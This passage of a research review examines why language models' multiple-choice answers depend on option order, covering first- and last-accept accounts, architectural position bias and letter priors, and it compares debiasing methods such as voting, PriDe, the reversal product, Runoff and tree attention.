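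A more direct test would have the model write "correct" or "incorrect" for every option before it answers. Counting those verdicts would give a and f, and the formulas could then predict accuracy at each position without fitting any parameters. Single traces could also show whether the model broke either rule on a given question. If it marks the correct option as correct, answering with a later option violates the first-accept rule, and answering with an earlier one violates the last-accept rule.

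Two complications could undermine this. First, after accepting A, a model may reject every other option to stay consistent, as in the snowballed hallucinations described earlier. The first and latest accepted options are then the same, so the model favours early options even though it checked the whole list. Comparing f before and after the first acceptance would reveal this. Second, the verdicts may not influence the answer. A tester could check this by changing one verdict from "incorrect" to "correct", letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether it switches to that option.

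### What existing traces show

The evidence from written reasoning is mostly indirect. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations, with or without a list to choose from. A judge model scored the written reasoning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.6 Luna on scales from 0 to 1.

| Property of the trace | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
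|---|---|---|
| How fully it compares the candidates | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Where it settles on an answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| How often the correct explanation stays in play | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Diversity of the explanations considered | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Incorrect traces settled at the same point as correct ones and considered more varied alternatives. If models failed mainly by stopping at the first acceptable candidate, incorrect traces should settle earlier and consider fewer alternatives. They did compare candidates less fully, which fits early stopping, but the correct explanation had also dropped out of consideration more often, which could reflect a low a as easily as a high f. That difference partly restates whether the answer was right, and the researchers did not systematically check the judge's scores. They report no verdicts by option position, so these figures can't give a or f for a place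 in the list.

Salimi and colleagues also tested models on cyberattack cases in which evidence arrived over four to six turns and the model had to name the attacker after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model gave the same name every time. It started with a wrong answer and ended with the correct one in only seven episodes. That looks much more like keeping the first acceptable answer than taking the latest, although the models answered each turn without written reasoning and had no list of options to choose from.

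*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025), a study of how reasoning affects confidence, includes one complete reasoning trace. The question asked which of four options is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model considered stridor (noisy breathing), bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), wheezing and rash in list order and called each one a symptom, which ruled out all four options. It had invented a reason to count bradycardia, the correct answer, as a symptom. It then wrote "However, the correct answer is" and chose bradycardia.

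A rule that picks among accepted options could predict this only by chance. But the model gave the same answer without reasoning, and its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher after the reasoning that contradicted it, so the choice evidently didn't come from the verdicts. Fu and colleagues picked the trace to illustrate flawed reasoning, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Following the last answer stated

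A model might choose a late option because it repeats whichever answer its reasoning stated last. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) gives the best evidence for this. Garcia gave models grade-school arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and independently varied whether the working and the final line ("The answer is X") were correct. The table shows how often two models then answered correctly.

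| Working | Final answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Corrupting the working barely affected scores when the final line was right, but corrupting the final line lowered them by about 60 points even when every step above it was right. The models could often solve problems without that line. On a set of 200 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 58% from the working alone.

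The position of a wrong answer mattered much more than who wrote the working. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer was the last step of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong final line 69% of the time after its own working and 63% of the time after working that Garcia supplied, a difference that chance could explain.

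If a model discusses options in list order, following the last stated answer is the same as applying the last-accept rule. A model that writes that B is correct and later that D is correct answers D. This account can therefore explain how last-accept works, as well as compete with false acceptance. But it weakens the part about hallucinated reasons. The quality of the reasons had little influence in Garcia's experiment, so a bare assertion that D is correct might be as effective as a false argument for it.

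The effect also fades in larger models.

| Model | Followed the wrong final line |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 98% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% |

These rates come from slightly different versions of the test, but the drop at 32 billion parameters is too large for those differences to explain. Any late preference in a strong current model probably has another cause. The arithmetic problems also had no answer options. Garcia found a rate of 76% on 150 commonsense questions with short text answers, so the effect isn't confined to numbers.

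Garcia also checked whether the small models had settled on an answer before reasoning. When Qwen 2.5-3B had to answer after its first step, it was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after the full solution. This result differs from the early decisions described in a previous section, perhaps because the result of a multi-step calculation is much harder to guess at once than a letter.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports a similar preference for the answer reached at the end of the reasoning. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to choose between its midway and final answers when the two differed. It chose the final one 95.1% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 97.7% on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories. When the midway answer was correct, the model chose it in only 6.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 0% on MuSR. By these figures, always taking the final answer would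 have scored about 63% and 47%, against the model's actual 63.4% and 44.1%, so letting the model choose did not improve accuracy. However, an answer reached later in the reasoning is not necessarily later in the list of options.

### A bare claim and an argument have opposite effects

The last-answer account predicts that a wrong claim does the most harm when it comes last. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) found that this holds only for claims without an argument. Ni used 300 four-option questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly every time in screening. A note in the prompt named the model's most likely wrong answer, and the model then wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before answering. Without a note, it answered about 1% of the questions wrongly.

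| Note | Error, note before the question | Error, note after the options |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is X" | 10.9% | 21.7% |
| The same, with a false argument | 67.2% | 40.4% |

The bare note's 10.9% is for a note at the end of the system message, which also comes before the question. The bare note did twice as much harm after the options as before the question, which the last-answer account predicts. Adding a false argument made the note much more harmful in every position, and most harmful when it came first.

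This is strong evidence that a fluent false argument can make a model accept a wrong option that it would otherwise almost never choose, which is one step of the hypothesis about hallucination. It also suggests that such an argument would favour an early option if the model wrote the argument near the start of its reasoning. But another model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote these arguments to be as persuasive as possible. A model's own false reasons may be much weaker, and they always come after the options.

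In another experiment by Ni, a note that gave only the right answer corrected 23% of a model's errors when the prompt included the model's wrong first answer and its reasoning, compared with 80% when the prompt left them out. Including a correct first answer and its reasoning similarly made the model less likely to switch after a wrong note. It made little difference whether the prompt attributed the earlier text to the model or to somebody else. A model that held on to options it had argued for in this way would tend to keep the first option it accepted, not the latest.

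### Reading later options as conclusions

Wang and colleagues suggest that models acting as judges read later text as a conclusion. This explanation doesn't require the model to reach a verdict on each option, so it predicts a late preference even in a model that answers immediately. DeepSeek-V3 showed such a preference when judging pairs of replies.

The account has trouble explaining why DeepSeek-V3 preferred early options on ten-option factual questions, where the last option should have looked just as much like a conclusion. It may still hold for long replies that resemble steps in an argument, but it fits poorly with short exam options such as "heat" and "light". The "wait, wait, wait" test can't settle this, for the reason given earlier.

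### What the architecture favours

Language models may also favour certain positions because of how they are built. Nearly all are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. The mask favours early text because information from the first token can reach the last through any token in between, while information from a late token has few such routes.

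Two other parts of the design pull toward recent text. Residual connections carry each token's own information unchanged into the next layer, and positional encodings, which tell the model where tokens stand, often give nearby tokens more weight. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe each layer by

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A spreads a token's attention over the tokens it can see, I leaves its information where it is, and λ is the weight of attention. Multiplying the R of every layer gives the influence of each token on the final one.

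A small example shows the effect. A two-layer model reads three options followed by "Answer:", each one token long, and every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The table gives each token's influence on the prediction.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Half attention (λ = ½) | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

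The second row is U-shaped because influence falls from the first option to the last, then rises at "Answer:". The last option can benefit only if attention favours nearby tokens, which positional encodings can cause.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) independently concludes that the mask increases the influence of early tokens and residual connections increase the influence of recent ones.

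However, the theory predicts influence, which may be as poor a guide to the model's choice as Lin and colleagues found attention to be. The model's design also stays the same when the prompt changes, so it can't by itself explain Qwen 3 8B's reversal on the investment choices. It could explain the reversal in combination with the model's written reasoning. After a long trace, that reasoning is the most recent text, so a pull toward recent text would favour the option the model discussed last.

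*Lost in the Prompt Order* provides the clearest experimental evidence on the causal mask. Putting the reading passage last lowered accuracy by 14.7 points in 21 models with a causal mask, but barely changed it in models whose tokens can attend in both directions. In the normal order, with the passage before the options, blocking the options' attention to the passage cut accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%.

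The loss also depended on the correct option's position: 22.4 points at A, 20.5 at B, 19.2 at C and 9.9 at D. The researchers attribute this to D being closest to the passage. But the mask hides the passage equally from A and D, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself. The models may instead have fallen back on a preference for D after losing much of their evidence. Either way, the loss was smaller when the correct option came later, and the models weren't judging the options one by one.

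Research on document order comes closer to the claim that reasoning changes which position a model favours. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) distinguish finding an answer in one document from combining two documents by step-by-step reasoning. They treat the first position as the best for finding an answer. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 72.5% with the right document first of 20 and 64.9% with it last. For reasoning, they expect the best results with both documents at the end of the list. They also say that a model finding an answer goes wrong at a few decisive tokens, and that correcting one puts it back on track, whereas in the reasoning task the order can change the whole course of the reasoning.

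If the order of options affected a model the way the order of documents does, reasoning could produce a late preference even if the model accepted no wrong options. But the model has to assess options as claims rather than use them as evidence, as it does with documents, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the model reasons.

### Preferences for letters

A preference for late options could also be a preference for late letters. Ok and colleagues estimated each open model's letter preference on 5% of the questions, then examined the remaining questions whose answers changed with the order. When the models answered directly, those answers leaned toward the letters the model had favoured in the 5% sample. The median similarity between the two patterns was 0.87 on four-option tests, where 1 is a perfect match, and −0.10 when the researchers scrambled the letters.

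A first-accept rule would make every model lean toward A, so the close match with each model's own preferred letters counts against it as a general account of direct answering. False acceptance could still help explain which answers change when the options are reordered, because if a model finds two options acceptable, its letter preference would decide between them.

It is less clear whether this preference survives reasoning, because the best evidence, from Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma, may depend on how the researchers read the models' answers. Researchers could test whether a late preference is for the last option or for its letter by printing the labels out of order and having the model reason before it answers.

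### Reasoning raises confidence most when the answer is wrong

The finding that seems to favour false acceptance most is that step-by-step reasoning makes models more confident in both right and wrong answers, but more so in wrong ones. Fu and colleagues gave seven models about 15,000 MMLU questions, with and without reasoning, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen letter. Reasoning raised this probability in all seven.

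The models' confidence therefore became a less reliable indicator of when they were wrong. The expected calibration error measures this by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time has an error of zero. The last two columns cover only the questions on which a model chose the same option both ways.

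| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

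Accuracy on the same-answer questions is identical with and without reasoning, so the increase in all seven models must come from confidence. Fu and colleagues suggest that convincing reasoning for an option makes its letter a more probable next token. They compare this to how people become surer of an answer by explaining it.

That is what we would see under false acceptance, where the model writes an argument for a wrong option and then accepts it. But on the same-answer questions, the model also chose the wrong option without writing an argument. The reasoning may have strengthened those errors, but it wasn't needed to produce them.

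Confidence may also rise more for wrong answers partly because it starts lower and has more room to rise. If a model is 90% confident when right and 60% confident when wrong, and reasoning halves the remaining doubt in both cases, its confidence rises by 5 points when it is right and by 20 when it is wrong. Once the reasoning has named an option, a high probability for that option's letter may mean only that the model is repeating itself, as in Garcia's experiments.

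*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) suggests that a preference may exist before the reasoning and influence it. The paper used a model's direct-answer probabilities to measure its initial beliefs, which were correlated with both the reasoning it wrote and how it used that reasoning to answer. On this account, a model that initially leans toward A argues for A and becomes more certain of it. This would fit the three models whose early preference grew in Buchanan and Foster's reasoning test, but not Qwen's reversal. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may either rationalise an existing preference or create a new one through the path it happens to take. Neither process requires the model to accept anything false, since both investments were reasonable choices.

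Fu and colleagues did not vary the order of the options, so their results can't show whether confidence rises more for early or late ones. Repeating the experiment with the same wrong option at A and then at D would show whether reasoning strengthens the error more at one position than at the other.

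## Which procedures make answers less dependent on option order?

Asking a question with the options in several orders and combining the answers makes the result more consistent but requires extra model calls. Judging each option alone, then comparing only the best few with each placed in every position, can remove the dependence on order. Correcting for a model's bias toward certain letters spreads its choices more evenly, but reordering the options still changes its answers about as often. As *ABCD* (2026) points out, most remedies require retraining, access to a model's internals or several passes, so the choice of remedy depends partly on whether the model is open.

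### Correcting a score and correcting a decision

Averaging a model's accuracy over every rotation of the options gives a fair benchmark score. A model that always answers A, for example, scores 25% on four-option questions. But the averaging happens after the model has answered, so each answer depends on order as much as before. In the invented ten-question test used earlier, average accuracy was 72.5%, but the answers to three questions still changed with the order, and the average doesn't help someone who asks one of those questions only once.

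Jeong and colleagues also correct only the score. They estimate how often a model picks each position on null prompts, then place correct answers more often in the positions it rarely picks. This requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't help someone who is asking the model for that answer. It may also overcorrect. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% each, regardless of content. If the tester places correct answers in proportion to one over each position's selection rate, the correct answer is at A on 4.5% of questions and at each other letter on 31.8%. The model then scores 12.7%, about half the 25% expected from random guessing.

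Correcting a single decision requires a procedure that works without an answer key and returns one option.

### Voting and averaging over orders

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) used a vote across three option orders in a system that answers questions about research papers. Claude Sonnet 5 saw each question with its options in the original order, reversed and rotated. Here is how such a vote might go for a model that tends to pick the last option when unsure.

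| Options shown as A, B, C, D | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| light, heat, solar, electrical | D | electrical |
| electrical, solar, heat, light | C | heat |
| electrical, light, heat, solar | C | heat |

Votes are counted by the option's content rather than its letter, so "heat" wins by two to one. If the model had answered D every time, "electrical", "light" and "solar" would have received one vote each. Chauhan's rule keeps the original answer in a three-way split, so the result would still depend on the order.

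On 50 test questions, the vote changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. Before the vote, the system chose D 22 times, which suggested a preference for the last option. It still chose D 20 times after the vote, so at least one of the four corrections was not a move away from D. Asking three times in the same order might also have fixed some of these errors.

Averaging needs the option probabilities as well as the model's answers, which are all that voting needs, but it can succeed where a vote ties. For example, Phi-3-mini answered A to the radiator question in all four rotations, so each option would get one vote. Averaging would choose "heat", because its probability averaged 0.40 in the three rotations where it was not at A, compared with 0.23 or less for each of the others.

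Khan and colleagues averaged the probabilities from all four rotations of the option list, which takes four calls. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B. To see how much order still mattered, they compared this average with the average from the four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, down from 42% and 28% for single orders.

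Some dependence remains because the starting order determines the set of rotations. Averaging over every possible order would remove it, but is practical only for short lists. For a decision model with 1.7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the gap between average and worst-case accuracy was 10.4 points with one order, 7.0 with two random orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, eight random orders left a slightly smaller gap than all ten rotations (7.8 points against 8.7), perhaps because rotations keep most options next to the same neighbours.

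### Dividing out a preference for letters

PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, is much cheaper. It assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is the product of a fixed preference for that letter, called the prior, and the model's belief in the option beside it:

P_observed(letter i) ∝ P_prior(letter i) × P_content(option at i)

The method works as follows:

1. Ask about 5% of the questions in all K rotations.
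2. For each of these questions, take the geometric mean of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every option has been beside every letter once, so the content affects all the letters equally. Rescaling the means to sum to one leaves the prior.
3. Average the priors from these questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once and divide each letter's probability by its prior.

Suppose the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter, and on one question the model gives A 0.45, B 0.35, and C and D 0.10 each. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.125 for A, 1.75 for B, and 0.5 for C and D, so the answer changes from A to B. With four options, the whole procedure takes an average of 1.15 calls per question.

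The prior is an average over questions, so it can't remove a preference that appears only on some of them. The estimate can also be poor. In Liu and colleagues' tests, which applied PriDe to positions, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy grew from 10.4 to 12.5 points. The increase came mostly from three small datasets with long lists of options. One had 200 questions, so PriDe had to estimate preferences for up to 151 positions from ten questions.

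### Why a lower bias score need not mean steadier answers

A common bias score is the standard deviation of the selection rates across letters. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok and colleagues prove that, over balanced orders, it is the product of two quantities:

bias score = flip rate × skew

The skew is the standard deviation of the selection rates on only the questions whose answers flip. Questions whose answers don't flip contribute equally to every letter, because the chosen option appears once in each position.

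In the invented test, three of the ten questions flip. Of the 12 answers to those three, ten are A, one is B, one is C and none is D. The skew is 0.339, and multiplying it by the flip rate of 0.3 gives a score of 0.102. If a remedy made the model always answer D, instead of always A, on one of those questions, the skew would fall to 0.177 and the score to 0.053, about half its former value. But the same three questions would still flip, and the model's answers to them would be no more useful.

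Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with the *reversal product*, which presents each question with its options in the given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. The table shows average results for open models on benchmarks whose questions have at least three options. The percentage changes are geometric means.

| Procedure | Calls | Flip rate | Skew | Spread | Accuracy | Same wrong option in every order |
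|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | about 1 | no change | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | 2 | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | about 2 | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe and the reversal product do about equally well when judged by the spread. But PriDe stopped the answers to 3.5% of questions from flipping and made the answers to another 2.7% flip, so the answers were hardly steadier overall. The choice of order also reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs, both before and after PriDe. The reversal product lowered this share to 10.6%.

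The reversal product works because reversing the options swaps A with D and B with C. If a model's preference declines steadily from A to D, every option gets the same total boost across the two orders, so the preference cancels exactly. A preference for A and D over B and C does not cancel, because an option at A or D gets the boost in both orders.

Steadier answers aren't always more accurate. When the reversal product stopped a model's answer from changing with option order, the answer settled on a wrong option about two times in five, usually the one the model had already chosen most often. This is why the share of questions the model answered with the same wrong option in every order rose by more than accuracy did.

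The two factors can also move in opposite directions. Ok and colleagues compared base models with further-trained versions. In about one pair in six, counting only clear changes, one version had the lower bias score and the other had the lower flip rate. The further-trained versions usually flipped less, but their remaining flips sometimes leaned so strongly towards certain letters that the bias score rose.

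### Which factor chain-of-thought prompting changes

Ok and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting only to check their analysis under another way of reading answers, so their results don't show which factor the prompting changes. *A, B, C, or Stable?* compares results with and without chain-of-thought prompting on 1,140 MMLU questions, each asked in every rotation of its options. It uses the standard deviation of recalls, which also equals the flip rate multiplied by a measure of unevenness. Here, unevenness is how much accuracy on the flipping questions varies with the position of the correct option.

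| Model | Flip rate, direct | Flip rate, reasoning | Deviation of recalls, direct | Deviation of recalls, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 53.3% | 5.6 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 13.1% | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2% | 33.8% | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |

In Llama, reasoning had much the same effect as PriDe. The flip rate hardly changed, but the unevenness (the deviation divided by the flip rate) fell by about 85%. A tester who looked only at accuracy by position would conclude that reasoning had almost eliminated the effect of option order in Llama, although more than half of its answers still changed with the order. Both the flip rate and the unevenness fell in GPT-4.1 mini, and neither improved in Qwen.

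A majority vote over all rotations was more accurate with reasoning than without it for all four models in the study, on both MMLU and a set of school science questions. Voting with reasoning requires K calls, each producing a written argument. Telling a model to be fair takes less computation but doesn't seem to work. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, and its deviation of recalls on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

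### Scoring each option alone, then comparing the best few

A program can easily make answers independent of the supplied order by sorting the options alphabetically before every call, provided the model always answers the same prompt the same way. But sorting does not remove the model's bias toward a position, which would then always favor the same options, such as those early in the alphabet.

*Consider, Then Choose* introduces a method called Runoff that deals with both problems:

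1. Ask the model about each option alone, as a yes-or-no question, and turn the answers into probabilities that sum to one across the options.
2. Keep the highest-scoring options until they hold 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three.
3. Rank these finalists by score, show them in every rotation of that ranking, and average the logarithms of their probabilities. The highest average wins.

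None of these steps uses the original order. The final comparison also excludes the options the model has ruled out, because their arrangement can change its answer, as described earlier. With 20 options and four finalists, the model reads each option once on its own and then the finalists in four rotations, for a total of 36 option readings. Averaging over every rotation of the full list would take 400.

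The table shows averages over five datasets whose questions have 3 to 20 options. The flip rate here is the share of answers that changed after the options were shuffled once.

| Model | Flip rate: one listing / all rotations / Runoff | Accuracy: one listing / all rotations / Runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% / 11.6% / 0% | 63.5% / 66.8% / 65.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.4% / 7.1% / 0% | 73.0% / 73.8% / 72.2% |
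| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2% / 6.6% / 0% | 75.4% / 77.2% / 77.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3% / 2.2% / 0.9% | 80.6% / 81.5% / 81.5% |

Jev's remaining flips arose because the service sometimes returned different probabilities for identical requests, which no ordering procedure can fix.

The researchers also tested the stages separately on the two open models. Choosing the option with the highest standalone score gave 63.3% accuracy with no flips. Comparing the finalists once, in ranked order, raised accuracy to 67.3%, still with no flips. Showing them in every rotation raised it to 69.0%, probably because the top-ranked finalist no longer always had the favoured position.

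Runoff can't recover a correct option that it drops in the first step. With Qwen3-8B, the finalists included the correct answer on 90% of questions. With the two open models, Runoff was 1.5 to 3.1 points less accurate than averaging over all rotations on MMLU-Pro, where many questions need reasoning. Some options, such as "all of the above", also make no sense alone. On questions with such an option, *A, B, C, or Stable?* found that choosing by standalone scores was 12 to 23 points less accurate than direct answering.

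The evidence on Runoff's speed is mixed. With 20 options, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question using Runoff and 308 using all rotations. In Liu and colleagues' implementation, Runoff was slower than all rotations with ten options (a median of 138 milliseconds against 90) but faster with 151 (2.8 seconds against 4.8).

### Splitting or shuffling a long list

Lin and colleagues tested two remedies for the loss of accuracy on long lists. *Partitioning* splits the candidates into small groups, has the model choose one from each, and repeats this with the winners until one remains. *Shuffling* shows the full list in several random orders and, if the model's choices differ, has it choose among them in a final call. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA with 160 candidates.

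| Procedure | Accuracy | Calls per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 seconds |
| Shuffling | 76.5% | 5.76 | 8.7 seconds |
| Partitioning | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 seconds |

Lin and colleagues report gains of roughly 20 points on both HotpotQA and the medical task, MIMIC. Partitioning took less time than shuffling, even though it needed more calls, because the calls were short and many could run at once.

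The gain from shuffling is less certain than the table suggests. When Lin and colleagues repeated the shuffling with five different sets of random orders, accuracy with 160 candidates averaged 54.4%, below the 57.5% for a single pass. They report this as evidence that the choice of random orders matters little, but don't explain why the average is 22 points below their main result.

Partitioning gives the model easier comparisons, but it eliminates the correct candidate if that candidate loses once. Groups of five would need 42 calls: 32 in the first round, then seven, two and one. Llama was 95.3% accurate on ordinary lists of five, so the same accuracy in each of the four rounds would give about 82% overall. It scored 71.0%, presumably because the later rounds compare the strongest candidates with one another. Groups of 10 or 20 generally did better and would need only 19 or 9 calls. Partitioning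 doesn't make the answer independent of option order, because the order of the original list can still determine which candidates are compared and where they appear in each group.

Both procedures weakened the preference for early candidates. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on these long lists but left that preference largely intact, and accuracy still fell sharply as candidates were added.

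### Changing the model

Training on shuffled options did little to reduce order dependence in Liu and colleagues' tests. Two passes through the training data, with a new option order each time, narrowed their model's gap between average and worst-case accuracy only from 10.4 to 9.8 points.

Changing how the model processes the options worked much better. With *tree attention*, each option's tokens can use the question but not the other options, and every option starts at the same position number, so the model has no information about their order. Only the final token, which produces the decision, uses all the options. A model trained this way matched the ordinary version's average accuracy of 67.9%, and its worst-case accuracy was also 67.9%, compared with 57.5% for the ordinary version. It still needed only one call per question, but each training step took about 20% longer.

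Applying tree attention to the ordinary model without retraining also removed the dependence on order, but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The method requires control over the model's attention, which users of commercial models don't have. Liu and colleagues tested tree attention only in decision models, so their results don't show whether it would help a model that reasons in text before answering.
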